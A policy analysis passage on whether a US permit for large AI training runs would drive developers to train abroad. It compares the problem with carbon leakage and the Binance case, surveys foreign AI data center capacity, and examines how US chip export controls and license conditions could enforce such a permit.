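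Those figures apply when the countries with the policy do nothing about imports. A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon released in making the goods. With that charge, the typical range of leakage fell to between −5 percent and 15 percent, with an average of 6 percent. (A negative figure means that emissions abroad fell too.) The adjustment removed more than half of the average leakage, but not all of it.

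These are all forecasts from economic models. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a newer review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, also found that forecasting studies generally report some leakage. The models also tend to assume that a group of countries acts together, and leakage falls as the group grows. One country with a compute permit would be a small group, although the United States has a far larger share of the world's AI computing than of its steel or cement.

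A border adjustment works for steel because officials can count it when it arrives at a port. George and colleagues note that such policies were designed for physical goods, whose movements are easier to track. Model weights don't pass through a port. A government could still put conditions on the sale of the model, but it would have to find out how the developer trained it without help from customs.

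### Binance and its American customers

Binance became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange without settling in any country for long. It started in China in 2017 and left within months, when the government shut down exchanges there. It went to Japan, whose financial regulator warned it in March 2018 that it was operating without registration. It then announced a move to Malta, but in February 2020 the Maltese regulator said it had never authorized Binance. By then Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was saying the company didn't have a headquarters in the usual sense.

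American law still applied to Binance because any exchange serving American customers had to register as a money transmitter, run checks against money laundering and keep out users under sanctions. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating these requirements and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned, and served a four-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

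Binance could have avoided most of this by giving up the American market. It announced in 2019 that it would block American users, but according to the Justice Department it kept its most valuable ones and helped them hide their locations. The department put Binance's profit from American users between 2017 and 2022 at about $1.6 billion. The biggest AI developers also depend on American customers, and would presumably find them just as hard to give up.

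The case is weaker as a deterrent. The penalty was about 2.7 times the profit, so a company that put its chance of being caught below roughly 37 percent would still have expected to profit. The plea also came six years after Binance began, and the exchange stayed in business. Late punishment is much better than none for a financial crime, but a fine that took six years would come long after a training run was over.

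Binance is also only one company, and it is famous because prosecutors caught it. Looking at Binance alone leaves out exchanges that served Americans from abroad and were never charged. The case is good evidence that a government can punish a company that moves abroad and keeps its home customers, but not of how often a government would succeed.

### What is different about AI training

The table compares AI training with the two cases that have measured or modeled leakage rates. "Less" means that a difference, taken alone, suggests less leakage from a compute permit than in the older case.

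| | Compared with Bitcoin mining | Compared with polluting factories |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility of equipment | Less | More |
| Supply of chips and power | Less | Less |
| Number of firms | Less | Less |
| Dependence on the home market | Less, if the law covers sales | More |
| Visibility | Less | More |

Mining machines are among the most mobile kinds of industrial equipment. Each works alone on an ordinary internet connection, and Chinese miners used to move theirs every year to follow cheap hydropower. Rauchs reported that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55 to 10 percent. Nobody could move a cluster of 100,000 AI chips this way, but a developer can rent chips abroad, which makes a training run more mobile than a factory.

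Owners would probably put the chips left at home to other uses, as the previous section assumed. George and colleagues estimate that when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 30 percent of its computing power switched to other currencies almost immediately. Ethereum's miners used general-purpose graphics chips, which are closely related to the chips in AI data centers.

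Supply, however, is a reason to expect AI training to move less readily than mining or manufacturing did. The exiled miners already owned their machines, China made most of the world's new ones, and no export control blocked shipments. Power was not much of an obstacle either, at least in the United States. The measured American increase of about 2,100 GWh a month equals 2.9 gigawatts of continuous demand, enough for 14 to 19 of the example clusters in the previous section. But miners could use small amounts of spare power at many sites, whereas a training cluster needs all its power at one site or a few. A polluting manufacturer could also buy ordinary machinery for a foreign plant without worrying that another government would block the order.

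Bitcoin mining in China involved a large number of operators, many of them anonymous. Probably no more than a few dozen companies could pay for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so a government can identify and monitor each one. These companies also depend more on their home market, since a miner earns bitcoins from the network and needs no Chinese customers, while an American AI company that trained abroad would usually want to sell in the United States. That would discourage it from training abroad only if the law also covered sales of models trained there. If the law doesn't, the company can leave more easily than a manufacturer could, because it pays no freight and usually no tariff to bring its product back.

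A cluster with 100,000 chips is too big to hide easily beside a small dam in the hills of Sichuan, so covert training at home should be rarer than covert cryptocurrency mining in China. But it is much harder to tell from outside what the cluster is doing. A factory's smoke and products show what kind of work it does, while a data center training a model looks a lot like one serving customers.

None of the older rates can simply be adjusted for these differences, because they push in opposite directions and nobody has measured their size. The rates also aren't comparable with each other, since the Bitcoin rate counts electricity, Hanna's counts foreign assets and output, and Branger and Quirion's counts tons of carbon. Each is also an average over many firms or plants. If ten developers planned runs of equal size and one moved abroad, leakage would be 10 percent, less than the carbon average.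 But every ton of carbon does the same harm, while training runs differ greatly in the harm they could do. If the developer that left was the only one the government would have refused, the permit requirement would not have prevented any training run.

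## Where large training runs could go

A developer that wants to leave soon can only use a foreign site that is already running or nearly finished. In late 2026, several are large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in most American proposals. We know of only one operating foreign site large enough for a run ten times that size. It is in Malaysia, and the owner of its chips is not publicly known.

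### Capacity by country and owner

Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 10 percent for China, ahead of the European Union, Norway and Japan. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5 percent.

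These shares are rough and partly out of date, but individual sites also show a clear American lead. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, and the five biggest are all American. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The total number of AI chips abroad is nevertheless large. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing. The copy that Globaia (2026) published that month adds up to 13.9 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 32 million worldwide. If a quarter of those are outside the United States, that is about 8 million. By the run-time formula, a six-month training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 184,000. There are more than enough chips abroad, but few places have 184,000 of them together.

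American companies own many of the AI chips located abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A permit requirement that applied only on American soil would not cover these companies' foreign sites, but extending it to American data center operators would.

Josh You (2026) estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the companies training the most advanced models use less than half of all AI compute, though he thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares could grow quickly. A developer looking for capacity abroad therefore has many possible suppliers, but most of their chips are already in use for other work.

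### Which sites could finish within six months

The table applies the run-time formula to the largest foreign sites for which we have estimates, with Colossus 2 for comparison. We assume 35 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, as before. The capacity figures come from Epoch AI.

| Operating site | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 2 | 23 |
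| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 6 | 57 |
| Google Waltham Cross, United Kingdom | 124,000 | 27 | 270 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | 40 | 398 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 41 | 413 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | 66 | 655 |
| Firmus Southgate, Australia | 46,000 | 72 | 719 |

The smaller run would fit at all of these sites with months to spare. It needs about 8,100 B200s to finish in six months, and clusters of that size are common enough that many would not appear in a list of the largest. The larger run fits only in Malaysia. Training at 8-bit precision would shorten it to 135 days at Waltham Cross, but it would still take slightly more than six months at Batam.

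These times are optimistic because they assume that one developer uses the whole site and that fast links connect the buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not they share a network.

Capacity estimates can change substantially. Globaia's September copy of the database listed Horinger at 117,000 H100-equivalents as of July. By November, Epoch AI had cut the figure to 81,000, largely because it concluded that one building wasn't open yet. The database also covers less than half of the world's capacity, so it may be missing one or two other foreign sites as large as the one in Malaysia.

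### Malaysia and its neighbors

Nusajaya is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 473 megawatts of computing equipment, a mix of Nvidia H100s and newer B300s, at a cost of $17.9 billion. About half of that is inferred. Four of the buildings still looked unfinished in April, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to complete and three more to fill. But the buildings running by January had 282,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do 10^27 FLOP in 119 days without the other four.

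Whether Nusajaya could host the larger run depends on who has the chips. DayOne runs the buildings, but Epoch AI lists the chip owner as unknown. BeBeez reports that DayOne has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If several tenants share Nusajaya, perhaps none of them has enough chips for the larger run.

Malaysia has other sites. The utility company YTL Power opened one in Johor in October 2025 with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Its customers include global cloud companies, according to W.Media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). OpenAI has agreed to take capacity at two Malaysian sites that Firmus, an Australian company, plans to build. Firmus's only running sites so far are in Australia and Singapore, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*.

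Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that there are 72 megawatts of B200s and B300s on the Indonesian island of Batam, a short distance from Johor. We don't know who uses the chips.

Public sources rarely show whether developers use any of these sites to train models or only to serve them to users. The same Nvidia chips can do both, so a site's current use is weak evidence of what a developer could do there next year.

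### The Gulf

The Gulf has the largest plans outside the United States, but very little confirmed capacity. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is a 1-gigawatt project for OpenAI on a campus that SiliconANGLE (2025) said would eventually reach 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site at zero megawatts on 23 November. It projected that the first 200 megawatts would open on 1 December with 253,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 132 days. 1 December has just passed, but the opening may well be late. The projection relied on a November 2025 satellite image and a comparison with a similar building in Ajman, which is more than a year late.

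Epoch AI expects the site to reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. It could then do 10^28 FLOP at 8-bit precision in under three months, and we know of no other foreign site that could. The most advanced developers may want even bigger runs by then, but they will probably be able to do them in the United States. Epoch AI expects two American sites to have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more by January 2028.

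Foreign sites may be too small for the largest training runs for some years, while more and more of them can handle a run of 10^26 FLOP. A permit with a fixed threshold would be easiest to avoid for developers whose runs are just above it.

In Saudi Arabia, the main builder is Humain, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. According to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, it planned to open 100-megawatt sites in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026, starting with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. We haven't seen confirmation that either site opened on time. At a B200's speed, 18,000 chips would take 82 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and more than two years to perform 10^27. Humain also hosts a large site with the American company Groq, but Groq's chips are for running finished models, so the site adds nothing to the country's training capacity.

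Humain's later plans are much larger, with a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to the trade publication Capacity. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes an agreement for what would be xAI's first major site outside the United States. The site would give an American developer its own foreign base, but we know of no opening date.

### Europe

Norway has cheap hydropower and two relevant sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) estimates that the American cloud company CoreWeave has 42 megawatts of Nvidia B200 chips in the south of the country. OpenAI may be the user, though Epoch AI calls that speculative.

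The other is at Narvik, in the far north, where the British company Nscale is building for Microsoft. Nothing was running there in July. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projected 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 megawatts by the end of 2026. That is more than twice as much computing per megawatt as at Nusajaya, so the projection is presumably based on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The date looks early, because Converge Digest reports that more than 30,000 Rubin chips are due at Narvik in 2027.

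By the formula, 265,000 H100-equivalents would finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 126 days. But Rubin chips gain most of their extra speed at low precision, so the run would probably take longer than six months at 16-bit precision.

Google's Waltham Cross site, north of London, has been running since September 2025 and has 88 megawatts of power and about 133,000 of Google's TPU chips. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, may use it, but another developer would need Google's consent and software written for TPUs. OpenAI's plan for a British Stargate site is on hold, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

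France is further behind. One of the largest campuses planned there is a 1.4-gigawatt site at Fouju, near Paris, backed by Nvidia, the AI company Mistral, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX. When the backers announced it in May 2025, they expected to open it in 2028.

### India, Japan and South Korea

India has the widest gap between plans and construction. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counted more than 8 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds that companies had committed to or planned, about 25 times the 322 megawatts under construction.

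The most relevant Indian project is a 168-megawatt site at Jamnagar that the conglomerate Reliance is developing for Meta. If it had as many chips per megawatt as Nusajaya, it could do 10^27 FLOP in about 161 days. In Blackridge Research's *Meta and Reliance Industries Strike Deal for 168 MW AI Data Center*, Mark Zuckerberg describes the site as a way to expand Meta's AI infrastructure globally, which could include training.

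Japan has large projects planned as well. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan* (2026) lists a campus at Tsukuba that could reach 1 gigawatt and a SoftBank AI site at Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, that could pass 300 megawatts. The first phase at Tomakomai is only 50 megawatts, about enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. A developer starting a new site near Tokyo could wait up to ten years for a grid connection, according to Introl's *Japan's $28 Billion AI Data Center Boom Collides with 10-Year Power Wait*. Introl sells data center services, so it has some commercial interest in the subject.

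Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, split among the government and four companies. The largest buyer would get about 60,000. Even if all 60,000 were in one place and as fast as B200s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take them 245 days. We know of no public count of how many of the chips are running.

### China

An American developer is very unlikely to train in China. Chinese capacity matters because Chinese developers can use it without an American permit.

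In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is about 5.5 percent based on Epoch AI's latest figures for the two sites. The 7 percent probably comes from an earlier figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Another building at Horinger should open in late December and bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A further building in early 2028 would bring it to 141,000, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP there would still take about 237 days.

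Horinger has nearly twice as much power as Waltham Cross but a third less computing, so electricity isn't what limits it. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has a similar problem, because its 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, provide only 32,000 H100-equivalents of computing. Huawei can't easily make up the difference by producing more chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of the fast memory these chips need, its output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

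Chinese developers can still exceed the American threshold. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and ran at 35 percent utilization, the cluster could do 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

### Installed chips and available chips

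A country with plenty of chips may have none available to rent. Humain's chief executive told Semafor that by August 2025 the company had sold all the capacity at its existing sites and those under construction. At Narvik, Microsoft is taking capacity that Nscale had originally meant for OpenAI. When a contract falls through, another large customer may be waiting to take the capacity.

Idle chips in existing data centers don't add much room for large training runs either. Epoch AI says data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their full power on average, partly because some chips are idle. But those chips are usually between jobs or awaiting repairs, and a training run needs the same large group of chips for months.

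The host country may also want some of the computing capacity for itself. The Saudi agreement with xAI includes offering the company's Grok models across the country, so part of the new site would presumably serve Saudi users. A host government could ask for a larger share once the chips are in the country, or cut the site's power during a shortage, as Kazakhstan did with its Bitcoin miners.

A developer that already has chips abroad can avoid most of these problems by swapping the work of two sites. Suppose a company trains in Texas and serves its Asian users from Malaysia. It can train in Malaysia and serve those users from Texas without getting more chips, though responses would be somewhat slower. If permits are required only for training runs, the serving in Texas wouldn't need one. The Malaysian site would need enough chips in one place and a fast enough internal network, but the swap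 could take weeks, while a new site takes a year or more.

A careful developer might still train at home because it worries that the host could gain access to its weights. But serving a model from a foreign site also puts its weights there. If a company already serves its best model from Abu Dhabi or Johor, training there would mainly add the risk of losing its training data, its methods and a new model before release.

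### Opposition to data centers in the United States

Local opposition to data centers gives American developers another reason to build abroad. Residents in many parts of the United States have fought new data centers over electricity bills, water use and noise, and some local governments have paused approvals. These delays are expensive. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that how quickly a data center gets power affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A company facing a long fight in Ohio may prefer to build in Johor even if it has no objection to a permit.

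The United States has so far kept its lead despite the opposition. Every site that Epoch AI expects to set a new size record through January 2028 is American. A report by Amelia Michael of the research group GovAI, quoted in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, found that the United States still has structural advantages over the UAE in building data centers.

But a foreign site is just as useful for avoiding a permit if the company built it for another reason, such as local opposition at home. In the decision rule above, a weak applicant with no foreign site stayed because building one took too long. An applicant that has already built abroad when the permit comes into force doesn't face that delay.

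## How US chip export controls affect the move

The American government has some power over these foreign sites, because nearly all of the large ones outside China use chips from American companies. An exporter often needs a license to ship such chips, and the government can refuse it or attach conditions. But the controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. They do little to stop an American developer from training in Norway, and since November 2026 they have made it easier for an American company to get chips into Malaysia than for a Malaysian company to do so.

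### Which chips need a license, and where

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022. It widened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A B200 does 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 36,000.

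The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800 and also includes some slower chips with high performance for their size. The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, is just above that threshold at 4,992. Any Nvidia chip that a developer would now choose for a run of 10^26 FLOP is far above it.

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the country and the recipient. BIS sorts countries into groups, including D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Group D:1 covers other national security concerns and includes Vietnam and Kazakhstan, while D:4 covers missile technology concerns and includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Exporting chips to a country in any of these three groups generally requires a license, unless BIS also lists the country as a close partner. Exporting them to Britain, Norway, Japan or South Korea generally doesn't.

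Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a license for advanced chips wherever they are located. The rule dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restated it in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary therefore needs a license for chips that an American company's Norwegian subsidiary can buy without one.

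Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers. The foreign direct product rule still brings them under American export law. It covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is powerful enough to be controlled and American technology, software or factory equipment played a specified part in making it. Every leading chip factory uses American equipment, so practically all advanced chips are covered. TSMC can't legally ship one from Taiwan to a buyer in China without an American license, even though neither company is American.

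A developer also can't easily avoid the controls by designing its own chip and having TSMC make it. Under a companion rule from January 2025, a chip factory has to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data center chip. The November 2026 rule left unapproved designers fewer ways to prove otherwise.

Export rules treat renting chips differently from buying them. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time through the cloud isn't subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows this exemption for data centers that serve Chinese companies, but not for those that serve American ones. An American developer can therefore rent 100,000 chips already running in Norway without anyone needing a license. Renting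 a running cluster is also the fastest way to move, so the controls are weakest where they would be most useful for enforcing a permit.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, was the closest the United States came to controlling where its own companies train AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights. One purpose was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

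The rule required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and then relaxed that requirement by country. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) describes three tiers. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Norway and Japan, where companies could get chips fairly freely. The second was most of the world, including Malaysia, India and the Gulf states. The third was China and the other embargoed countries, which could get almost none.

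A second-tier country could import chips equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting small orders and specially approved data centers. At 35 percent utilization, those chips would take 67 days to do 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold, and about 22 months to do 10^27. In practice, the cap would have prevented a 10^27 run but not a 10^26 run.

A large American cloud company could get around the country cap by applying for approval as a trusted operator. Under the limits usually cited, an approved company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could hold no more than a quarter outside the United States and the first-tier allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

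Those limits would still have let a very large company put many chips abroad. If the five biggest American owners still hold 71 percent of the world's roughly 32 million H100-equivalents, they average about 4.5 million each. A company with that many could have put 7 percent of them, or 315,000, in Malaysia, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 106 days. It could also have put more than 2 million in Norway or Japan.

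A smaller company with 200,000 H100-equivalents in total could have placed only 14,000 in Malaysia, and these would have needed eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP. But it could have rented computing power from one of the largest companies. The rule limited how much computing power a company held abroad, not how it was used, so a cloud company could have used its whole foreign share for training and served its customers from its home country.

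The Diffusion Rule probably wouldn't have kept American training runs at home. It would have sent more of them to allies, which would still help a government that wants to regulate training, because it would need to reach an agreement with fewer countries.

BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. American allies and AI companies had also objected, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Poland and Switzerland, for example, were in the rule's second tier.

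BIS promised a simpler replacement, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned one. The old rule stayed on the books, but no one enforced it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk for themselves. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release announcing the decision was legally a rule.

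BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. That removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on model weights (classification number ECCN 4E091). The control covered closed models (those with private weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It regulated weights leaving the country, so it wouldn't have stopped a developer from training abroad and bringing the weights home. But if the government had halted a run after it passed 10^26 operations, the developer might have needed a license to send the unfinished weights to a foreign cluster, depending on the country. That rule no longer requires one.

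According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's license exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope it gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that scope, if BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Norway, the requirement could cover chips that TSMC ships there directly from Taiwan.

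### The November 2026 rule and its exclusion for American companies

The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also restores the earlier license requirements for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies adding these five countries by citing an unusually high risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Malaysia and Indonesia have two of the largest foreign sites that a developer could use today.

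For those five countries, however, the exporter doesn't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter only has to report the transaction.

Suppose a Malaysian AI company and the local subsidiary of an American one each order 10,000 B200s for neighboring buildings in Johor. The first order needs an export license, which BIS may refuse or take months to decide on. The second can ship right away. An American developer is therefore freer to train a large model in Malaysia than a Malaysian developer is. This is reasonable if the worry is that chips will reach China, but it is backwards for enforcing a compute permit, because American developers are the ones with a reason to leave.

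The rule may even help American developers move training abroad. Local companies will have more trouble buying chips, and the limits on Chinese customers should free some capacity in the region, perhaps a gigawatt by the estimate quoted earlier. Americans looking for a cluster in Johor would have less competition.

It isn't clear how broad the exclusion is. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "consignees or end users". If an American developer that rents a whole building counts as the end user, a Malaysian data center company could perhaps buy the chips for it without a license, which would benefit operators such as DayOne.

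The exclusion does give companies a reason to remain American. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape a permit that applied to American companies would need a license for chips there, and so would a new company started there by former employees. But neither would need one in Norway or Japan. BIS also learns from the reports which American companies have large clusters in the five countries, so the government would know where to look for a training run there.

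### The Gulf states

The exclusion doesn't appear to extend to the Gulf. BIS grants it only for the five added countries. Saudi Arabia and Qatar fall under the restored requirement for group D:4, so an American developer building in Riyadh needs a license just as a Saudi developer does.

In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of close partners but kept the license requirement for advanced chips. Exporters can skip the license only if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes the country's government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. It excludes Emirati state-owned companies, though BIS promises to look favorably on applications involving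 the investment fund MGX.

OpenAI and G42 can therefore equip Stargate UAE without a license for each shipment. But G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, they will have to apply to keep it if they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, and Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. The deadline gives Washington power over the site because Stargate UAE isn't due to reach its full size until 2028, so most of the chips would presumably arrive after the deadline.

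Anthropic isn't on the list. It can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days. Anthropic might also be able to rent chips from Amazon's Emirati subsidiary, since BIS has generally not treated cloud customers as receiving the chips. But the Emirati rule requires all end users to be on the list, and a customer that rented a whole cluster for months would look a lot like an end user.

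| Destination | American developer | Local developer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Norway, Japan, South Korea | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, but the exporter reports | License |
| United Arab Emirates | No license if on the approved list | No license for government agencies, G42 and Core42 |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | License | License |

Less is public about the Saudi terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, under security and reporting requirements, and allowed G42 the same number. We know of no published version of the detailed conditions. At a B200's speed, 35,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in six weeks and 10^27 in 14 months. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if other Gulf states get similar treatment.

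These deals are part of a broader effort to sell American AI abroad. An executive order from July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports "full-stack" packages of chips and the models and software that run on them. Exporters in the program still have to follow the license rules. But if the program succeeds, it will put more large clusters of American chips in friendly countries, giving developers who want to avoid a permit more places to train.

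### Making a permit a condition of the chip license

BIS could in principle use chip licenses to enforce a compute permit abroad. A buyer would have to promise that nobody would use its chips for a training run above the compute threshold without a permit, and the data center would check for one before giving a customer access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sets conditions on chip exports that go beyond who receives the chips. Since October 2024 it has been able to pre-approve foreign data centers that meet its standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set terms for selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, including a cap on volume and checks on who uses the chips remotely.

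The November rule is an even better model for a permit condition because it depends on how a data center uses its chips. It requires a license when an exporter knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. A permit condition could instead require a license when the exporter knows that the data center will host training runs that lack a permit.

BIS would have fewer sites to watch than under the November rule, which applies above 12 million TPP, or about 333 B200s. Doing 10^26 FLOP in six months takes about 8,100 B200s, 24 times as many. BIS could also act quickly, since export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. But a later administration could drop the condition just as quickly. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS stopped it with a press release.

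The condition would have to apply almost everywhere, because if it covered only Malaysia, developers would go to Norway. It would also have to include American companies, which the November rule deliberately exempts in the five countries. BIS would in effect bring back the worldwide license requirement that allies and the industry fought in 2025, though with a much narrower purpose.

#### Chips that are already abroad

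By the rough estimate in the previous section, about 8 million H100-equivalents are already outside the United States. Their owners made no promise about permits when they bought them. Under the November rule, BIS can require a license for chips already abroad if a data center starts using them to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

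Both approaches are weaker for enforcing a compute permit. If a cluster has been training models since it opened, its owner can argue that another training run isn't a new use. Morrison Foerster already calls some of BIS's legal claims about earlier deployments contestable. The threat to cut off future chips should work on a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation to stay in business, but it would matter much less to someone who wants to do one forbidden run on chips they already have.

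This problem shrinks with time, because old chips wear out and newer ones do far more work. But if Congress debates a permit for two years, buyers will have that long to stock up on chips that come with no conditions.

#### Chips the United States doesn't control

Huawei's chips are the main alternative to American ones. Chinese factories also use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule may legally cover many of these chips, but American officials can't inspect a factory in Shanghai. Supply is a more serious limit, because Huawei is short of fast memory. For the next few years, few developers outside China could find enough Chinese chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. But a permit condition would give foreign buyers another reason to choose Huawei once it has chips to spare.

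#### Resale

A buyer can accept a condition and then resell the chips to someone who hasn't. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If officials can't be sure where that many chips are, they are unlikely to know what the chips are being used to train.

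Resold chips are most useful for training when they are together in one place, which also makes them easier to find. But 8,100 B200s need only about 12 to 16 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers use. A cluster for 10^27 FLOP would be much harder to hide.

#### Inspectors

Traditional export enforcement checks whether goods went where the exporter said they would, which an official can do by visiting a warehouse and comparing serial numbers. To enforce a permit condition, officials would have to know what the machines had been computing for the past few months. BIS would need people who can read a cluster's job records and tell training from ordinary customer use, and it would need permission to send them. BIS has export control officers in the Emirates, but we know of no estimate of how many inspectors a worldwide permit condition would require.

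Data center operators would have to do much of the work of checking how customers use the chips. Under export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so an operator couldn't protect itself by not asking what a customer was doing with 8,000 chips. Nvidia, though, usually can't predict what a cloud company's customers will train two years after the sale.

A host government could also refuse to let American officials in. In the November rule, BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. That threat might persuade Malaysia, but carrying it out against Norway or Japan over a training run that was legal there would do the United States considerable harm.

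Congress could more simply require American developers to hold the permit wherever they train. A condition on chip exports would add the most for developers that have no American parent company or customers but still need American chips.

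## Chinese developers' use of data centers abroad

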